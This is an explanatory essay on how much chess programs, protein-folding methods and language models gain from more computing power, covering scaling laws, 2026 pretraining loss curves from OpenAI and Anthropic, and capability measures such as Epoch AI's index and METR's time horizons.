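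The best chess program's rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose fairly regularly from 1984 to 2018 except for a jump in 2008, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. That year, the association switched to test computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the average program gained 120 points. If the new computers were eight times as fast, programs gained about 130 Elo per tenfold increase in speed. This is roughly half the historical figure, partly because chess programs cannot make full use of extra cores.

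In protein folding, the effect of compute alone looks far smaller than the table suggests. The research group behind Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, gave the same method more and more compute. For the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase raised the score by 0.3 points according to Thompson and colleagues' table, or by 3 percent according to their text. Even at 3 points per tenfold increase, raising the method's score from about 32 to 62 would have taken ten billion times as much compute.

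Two of the five systems behind the 6.7-point estimate are versions of AlphaFold, the DeepMind neural network that transformed the field. AlphaFold used a great deal of compute, but it also used a new method, learning from protein structures that biologists had already worked out. A line fitted to five points cannot show how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from the new method.

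### Faster computers or better chess programs?

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate by Hippke that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1994. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke measured how fast Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, runs on old processors and revised the estimate to a home computer from about 1997.

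Software still had a large effect. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second. In Hippke's benchmarks, Stockfish 8 examines about 6,000 per second on a 1995 processor and 127,000 on a 1999 one. Better software therefore made up for examining less than a thousandth as many positions per second, although a program that judges each position more carefully also does more work per position.

Hippke also played Stockfish 8 against itself, repeatedly halving its thinking time. The table groups the results into three ranges, each covering a sixteenfold increase in compute.

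| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 747 Elo |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 335 Elo |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 81 Elo |

If the program stays the same, returns to compute fall faster than a logarithmic formula predicts. The historical trend probably stayed straight because programmers kept introducing better methods as the gains from hardware shrank.

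Draws may explain some of the flattening in chess. Regan points out that a strong program might draw some of its games against any opponent. If it drew one game in ten against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's rating would be only about 510 points higher. A program close to the perfect player's rating cannot gain many more points, however much compute it has.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play the board game Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using the self-play method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Once a network could beat random play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until the network played perfectly. In this range, a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones used the same training method throughout, so the gains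 came from compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

Estimates of hardware's share in chess progress vary. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades and that hardware was responsible for perhaps half, though the data were noisy. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one, while good home processors had become only eight times as fast. Giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress.

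That is probably too high. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure the gain from software alone. The total gain is the gap plus the 189 points from hardware, so hardware's share is roughly a quarter to a third. The experiment covered only fast games, and Hippke cautions that the split depends on how many years one compares.

### Progress after cheap computing

Thompson and colleagues concluded that progress in many fields would slow as Moore's law broke down. While computing kept getting cheaper, users could afford exponentially more of it. Without falling prices, the same growth in compute would require exponentially more spending. At 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining 100 points takes 2.6 times as much compute, so gaining 500 would require a computer more than 100 times as expensive.

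Progress in chess programs has not slowed in this way. The Stockfish project reports that its program gained at least 400 Elo between 2016 and 2021, or about 80 a year. The project's own tests exaggerate gains, but even if the true gain was only 60 percent as large, as in Hippke's comparison, it was 48 Elo a year, which is above the long-run average. The project also says that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality, which helps a user as much as a computer six times as fast. Version 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 Elo stronger than version 18, according to the project.

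These improvements also used computing power, mostly before games rather than during them. Since 2020, Stockfish has judged positions with a small neural network, which its developers now train on hundreds of billions of positions. Volunteers lend their computers to test each proposed change to the program.

Weather forecasting methods have changed too. In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced GraphCast, a neural network trained on about four decades of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional model on most measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while the conventional model needed a supercomputer. But GraphCast still depended on a conventional model, which meteorologists had used to reconstruct the past weather in its training data.

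## How much do language models gain from more computing power?

Language models predict text better as their training compute grows, and the improvement is slow but closely follows a simple formula. In one of the two best-known fits, ten times the compute lowers a model's total prediction error by about 11 percent. In the other, it lowers the avoidable part of that error by about 30 percent. The resulting gain in ability is harder to estimate, because a small fall in prediction error can come with a large gain in skill, and since 2024 developers have made models much more capable by methods that leave this error almost unchanged.

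### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems, and the training program adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. Pretraining loss measures the result of only the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, a model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 2.3 for 10 percent and zero for 100 percent. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is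 e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

### Power laws with and without a floor

A scaling law for language models is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. Chess ratings, by contrast, rose by a roughly fixed amount with each tenfold increase.

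The best-known early example comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues. They found that

L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>,

where L is the loss, C is training compute and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, which is about a million. In the paper's own chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold.

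This formula implies that the loss would approach zero if a developer had enough compute. But no model could predict every word of a text it has never seen, because writers can continue most sentences in more than one way. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind therefore included a floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

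L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 / D<sup>0.28</sup>,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinitely much text. The other two terms are the avoidable loss, one part due to the model being too small and the other to its having seen too little text.

Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed amount must trade model size against training text. With the best split, both avoidable terms shrink in proportion to C<sup>−0.154</sup>, where the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable loss by 0.70, and halving that loss takes roughly 90 times the compute (2<sup>1/0.154</sup>).

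The table starts each kind of law at the loss that Hoffmann's formula gives for 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. The logarithmic column falls by the same amount at every step, and that amount equals the first drop under the power law without a floor.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Logarithmic | Power law, no floor | Power law, floor of 1.69 | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
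| 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.85 | 1.85 | 2.01 | 0.32 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.37 | 1.47 | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.77 | 0.08 |

The logarithmic law and the power law without a floor are hard to tell apart at first, because an exponent as small as 0.05 makes the power law bend very gradually. They diverge later, since only the logarithmic law would reach zero, at about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP.

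### Are these returns poor?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that large increases in compute bring only small gains in accuracy. He defines a model's accuracy as one divided by its loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Under the 2020 law, compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of weights as the 13th, and the amount of text as the 11th. Computer scientists roughly regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as some fixed power of what is wanted, but they rarely have powers above three in mind.

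Ord makes the same point with models people have used. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each was visibly better than the last, but in most other activities people would expect at least that much improvement from 70 times the resources. He concludes that the scaling laws show poor but predictable returns.

However, the size of the exponent depends on what counts as error. If accuracy is one divided by the avoidable loss, the part above the floor, compute has to grow as only about the 6.5th power of accuracy. Halving the avoidable loss then takes about 90 times the compute, so a 70-fold increase, the step from one GPT generation to the next, cuts it almost in half. Ord takes the 2022 law as worse news than the 2020 one because the total loss flattens out as it nears the floor. He is right about the total loss. Under the same formula,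 no amount of compute would halve the total loss of 2.33 in the table, because half of 2.33 is below the floor.

Subtracting the floor seems fairer, since no model could get below it. But the floor is an estimate, which the researchers obtained by extending a fitted curve far beyond any model they trained. If the true floor is lower, more of the loss is avoidable, and the avoidable part has been falling more slowly than the formula suggests.

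Even the more favourable figure implies large costs. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated it did up to 2025, a 90-fold increase takes just under three years and a millionfold increase more than eight. A developer with a fixed budget, relying on chips that improve by 49 percent a year, would wait about 11 years for the 90-fold increase and 35 for the millionfold increase.

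Ord accepts that progress over time has been impressive and that higher spending could still be worthwhile. When the scaling laws were discovered, AI developers were spending so little that they could increase their compute by a factor of thousands before it cost more than a large company could afford. He also accepts that practical benefits may grow much faster than measures of quality. If a slightly better model can take over a far more valuable set of tasks, revenue could rise faster than compute costs.

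### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens matter little to whether an answer is right. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a piece of reasoning succeeds, and that a model's probability of predicting that token correctly rises from 10 to 90 percent. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.002. The loss curve would barely show this improvement, even though the model now usually succeeds at the reasoning.

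Small errors also add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so in 90 percent of attempts. The length of task it has an even chance of completing without a mistake rises from 69 steps to 693, because that length is inversely proportional to the error rate.

This gives one argument that returns can be better than logarithmic. If every tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate per step by 30 percent, as in Hoffmann's law for the avoidable loss, the length of task a model could manage would grow about 1.4-fold each time. Task length would then follow a power law, with each tenfold increase adding more length than the last. Even so, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the manageable task only about three times as long. The calculation also assumes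 that errors in practical work fall at the same rate as the avoidable loss and that a single error ruins the task. The second assumption is often untrue of a model that can check and correct itself.

People who train models report that lower loss brings broad improvements that are hard to specify in advance. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes a member of the team behind that OpenAI model as saying that lower test loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". This is the impression of an insider with a product to defend, but there is good evidence that the improvements are hard to specify. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a collection of reactions to OpenAI's loss figures, thezvi (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers can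 forecast the loss of a model ten times as expensive without knowing what it will be able to do.

Tests of specific abilities are limited in a different way, because scores can't exceed 100 percent. Suppose that ten times the compute always multiplies a model's odds of answering correctly by ten. A model that starts at 1 percent would then score 9, 50, 91 and 99 percent after successive tenfold increases. The third increase adds 41 points and the fourth adds only 8, even though the fourth cuts wrong answers to about a ninth. A curve that flattens near the top of a test is therefore not evidence that more compute has stopped helping. The curve is also flat near the bottom, so a test that is too hard can hide early progress.

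### Paying for longer answers

Until 2024, most extra compute went into training. In September of that year, OpenAI introduced o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Increasing inference compute, which is used to run a finished model, then became another way to improve results.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high school students. One showed accuracy rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute spent on each answer. The points lay close to straight lines in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Ord argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that such charts make these logarithmic returns look better than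 they are. Readers are used to charts like those of Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line represents exponential growth.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each chart covers roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, using more inference compute to produce longer answers raised accuracy from about 20 percent to nearly 80, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. Each additional ten points therefore took a little more than twice the compute. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about a third to about two thirds, only about half as much for each tenfold increase. The same gain therefore requires squaring the factor, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

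A developer pays for training once, and every later answer benefits, but it pays for inference compute again with every question. A method that doubles the cost of each answer is therefore cheap for a model used on a few hard problems and expensive for one that serves a billion people.

#### Comparison with brute force

Even a crude method can produce a straight line of this kind. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, had language models attempt the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. According to Ord, the share of problems solved looked roughly linear on a logarithmic axis between about 20 and 80 percent.

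Suppose a test has equal numbers of four kinds of problem, which a model solves on average once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. With one attempt per problem, it solves 3 percent of the test. It solves 19 percent with 10 attempts, 43 percent with 100, 68 percent with 1,000 and 91 percent with 10,000. Between 10 and 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 25 points. After that, the gains shrink because few problems remain unsolved. The score rises logarithmically because the problems vary so widely in difficulty that each tenfold increase in attempts brings the next kind within reach.

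Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, but notes that the published chart doesn't prove it. Brute force also works only where someone can easily recognise a correct answer, such as a computer program that passes its tests, whereas a reasoning model has to settle on one answer itself.

The charts for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, were even harder to interpret. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, o1 had scored at most 32 percent, and o3 reached 88 percent a few months later. But the high-compute version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. When OpenAI announced the result, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for these puzzles. Because OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost, readers could not tell from the chart how much of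 the gain came from a better model and how much from spending more.

Ord argues that a real improvement should make the line steeper or raise the level at which it flattens out. Skipping pointless replies in chess made the line steeper, because it roughly halved the exponent in the compute needed to look ahead and so doubled the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Moving the line to the left, so that the same score takes a third as much compute, helps by a constant factor, but the compute needed for the next improvement still grows just as fast. His standard for comparison is a 2024 chart from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which compares language models with human experts on machine learning research tasks. The experts' scores rose much more steeply with the time they had than those of any model. The shallow logarithmic returns were therefore a property of those models,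 and a method that used long efforts as well as people do would gain more from the same increase in compute.

### The loss curves of 2026

Leading developers had long kept their loss figures secret. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published those figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key quantity to follow. He proposed that developers use this measure to set shared limits on how fast they advance.

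OpenAI measures the loss on its own private program code. According to Lockwood's notes, it chose this code because it knows the code is not on the internet, so no model can have memorised it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

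Pretraining changed little between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, as thezvi notes. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. The loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model by November 2026. In perplexity terms, average uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of 2.5 equally likely choices to 2.1.

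The method of measurement could explain part of this pattern. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects any per-token average, and it isn't clear whether the published figures correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. The tokenizer change could not explain the acceleration in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

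Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own loss curve. The values appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Kaplan wrote that loss is an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that only the slopes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their levels, because each company tests on its own code.

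| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, about twice as fast. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, but much less than OpenAI's.

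Both curves plot loss against time, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute, which the company has not published. Loss could fall faster because of more compute, better data or better methods, and Anthropic attributes most of the recent progress to its methods. The curves refute the idea, common in 2025, that pretraining had reached a plateau, but they cannot show whether a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss more than it did in 2020.

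### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Loss alone is not a sufficient measure of progress, because models with equal loss can differ in capability. The table combines the published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which summarises a model's results on many tests in one number. All the figures are from 机器之心's report, and the losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

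| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The three Sonnet models predict text equally well, yet the last scores over 10 points higher than the first. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which also taught o3 to make use of long answers. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and a score 10 points higher, but it still scores 12 points below o3 despite its clearly lower loss.

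Developers could get such gains from reinforcement learning with little extra compute as long as they had done little of it. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1 percent of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9 percent. If it already takes as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Even if each tenfold increase brought the same improvement, the returns on total compute would look excellent in the first case and poor in the second. Some of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 was therefore probably a one-time benefit of starting from a low base, like the fast growth of training runs before 2020.

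Among models trained in similar ways, a lower loss still tends to go with a higher score. Of Anthropic's recent models, Fable 5 has a loss of 0.250 and a score of 169.9, Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4, and the unreleased model of November has a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. But an internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) and a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4).

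Developers can also change the loss without changing the finished model much. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples are how a developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining and how the test text is formatted. Customers never see the loss, so a company that wanted to stay under a limit could let it get worse at almost no commercial cost. This is mainly an objection to basing rules on loss, but it is also a reason for caution about small differences in loss between models trained differently.

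In 2026 the two measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but improvement in its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes an explanation that METR proposed on December 5. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering, and that the loss doesn't reflect this because it is measured before a model answers. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, the return on inference compute depends on the model, and a slope like the one in o1's chart applies only to the model that produced it.

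## How fast have measured AI capabilities risen as compute has grown?

AI progress looks linear on one measure and exponential on another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or about 20 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, and by late 2026 that length was growing about tenfold a year, faster than training compute. Some of the improvement on both measures came from better methods, so these comparisons overstate the effect of compute.

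### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one score

Scores on a single benchmark, or standard test, flatten near zero and 100 percent, so the ECI combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty to cover a longer period. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. The visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the unusual machine learning problems of WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72 percent. On WeirdML, the same model should score 59 percent. A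 model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 percent on ARC-AGI and 39 percent on WeirdML.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results connect those benchmarks. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

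*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that describing a model's capability with one number oversimplifies it. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which would raise its ECI without making it better at other work.

### How METR measures task length

METR introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It gives models a set of software tasks and relates their success to the time a skilled person needs for each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original formula as

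log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log<sub>2</sub> t,

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2<sup>a/b</sup>. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, so it completes roughly half of the tasks that take a software engineer 4 minutes.

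If a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 0.7, each doubling of task length halves its odds of success. It would complete about 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and METR's formula ignores how long the model works on it. To time the tasks, METR had software engineers attempt them, typically about four times per task, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

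### The ECI trend and the acceleration of 2024

The best score on Epoch AI's ECI barely rose in the year after GPT-4's release, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models scored 135 to 136 in September 2024, and the full version of o1 scored 142 that December. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November.

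In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. Judging by the two benchmarks' curves, a 14-point gain would raise a model from 20 to 82 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 20 to 43 percent on WeirdML.

Epoch AI's best fit was that progress sped up in April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90 percent faster. METR's time horizons showed a smaller acceleration, of 40 percent, in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. However, April was five months before the first reasoning model came out. The April date also depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90 percent interval of 115 to 133. If GPT-4's true score is near the bottom of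 that range, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks and the later acceleration was smaller.

The acceleration may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to rule out an acceleration.

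### From four minutes to a working week

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double depends on the period measured. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the yearly growth is calculated from the doubling times.

| Period | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
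| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The January figures are based on few models and depend on the choice of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised others, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes.

By then the tasks were becoming too easy. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the 95 percent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,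 METR reported only that the horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours and at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure.

On November 20, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and also gives the 3.6-month doubling time. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, so a working week is near the top of her range.

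*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. The November doubling time is longer than the 89 days measured since 2024 but shorter than the 131 days measured since 2023. The tasks also changed, so the difference is too small to show whether growth has slowed.

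The update also tested models on work that is harder to grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result and does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week.

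### How reliable are the doubling times?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical engineers, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be off by the same factor of 2.3, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had used stronger engineers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

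Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem when they compared their estimates of each task's difficulty for AI models with the time it took people. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so this uneven scale may explain some of the 2024 acceleration in METR's data. It can't explain continued fast growth above 30 minutes.

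*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar calculation for a separate benchmark, WeirdML, with time horizons doubling about every 5 months between June 2023 and February 2026. The horizons themselves are doubtful because language models estimated the human times, but they still grew exponentially at a broadly similar rate.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own index

Anthropic's AECI also uses internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Until early 2026, the company's best scores rose in a nearly straight line, by about 15.5 points a year. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February, and Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored about 161. At the earlier rate, the best score in April would have been about 156, so Mythos Preview was roughly 5 points, or four months, ahead of the earlier trend.

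Anthropic's estimate of how much the slope had changed depended on where it assumed the change began. Growth rose to 28.8 points a year if the change began at Opus 4.5, and to 67.4 if it began one release later, at Opus 4.6. One unusually strong model can have a large effect on such an estimate, and Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend line.

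Later models' scores are evidence of a lasting change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an AECI of 140.5 in February 2025. If scores had risen by 15.5 points a year from there, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 165 when Anthropic released it in September 2026, but it scored 177.4.

METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress with access to the company's internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at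 Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR's wider conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

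### Capability gained from ten times the compute

Training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Dividing the annual rise in the best ECI score by that figure gives

14 / 0.7 = 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth of compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which implies a gain of 18 to 23 points per tenfold increase in compute. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used in recent training runs, as Anthropic's disclosure suggests, compute grew more slowly and the gain per tenfold increase was larger. For models without reasoning, a gain of 6 points a year is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase.

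Time horizons multiply instead of adding, so the equivalent calculation divides one growth rate by another, using logarithms. Over the period from 2019 to 2025, horizons grew 3.6-fold a year, and

log 3.6 / log 5 = 0.8.

The horizon therefore grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.8, so ten times the compute went with a horizon about 6 times as long. At the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023, the power is 1.2, and ten times the compute goes with a horizon 16 times as long. At the 3.6-month doubling time of November 2026, the power is 1.4 and the multiple is 27, if training compute was still growing fivefold a year. A power above 1 means that horizons grew proportionally faster than compute, the opposite of diminishing returns.

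Some of the gain came from better algorithms and training data, but both calculations attribute all of it to compute. They also leave out the growing use of inference compute.

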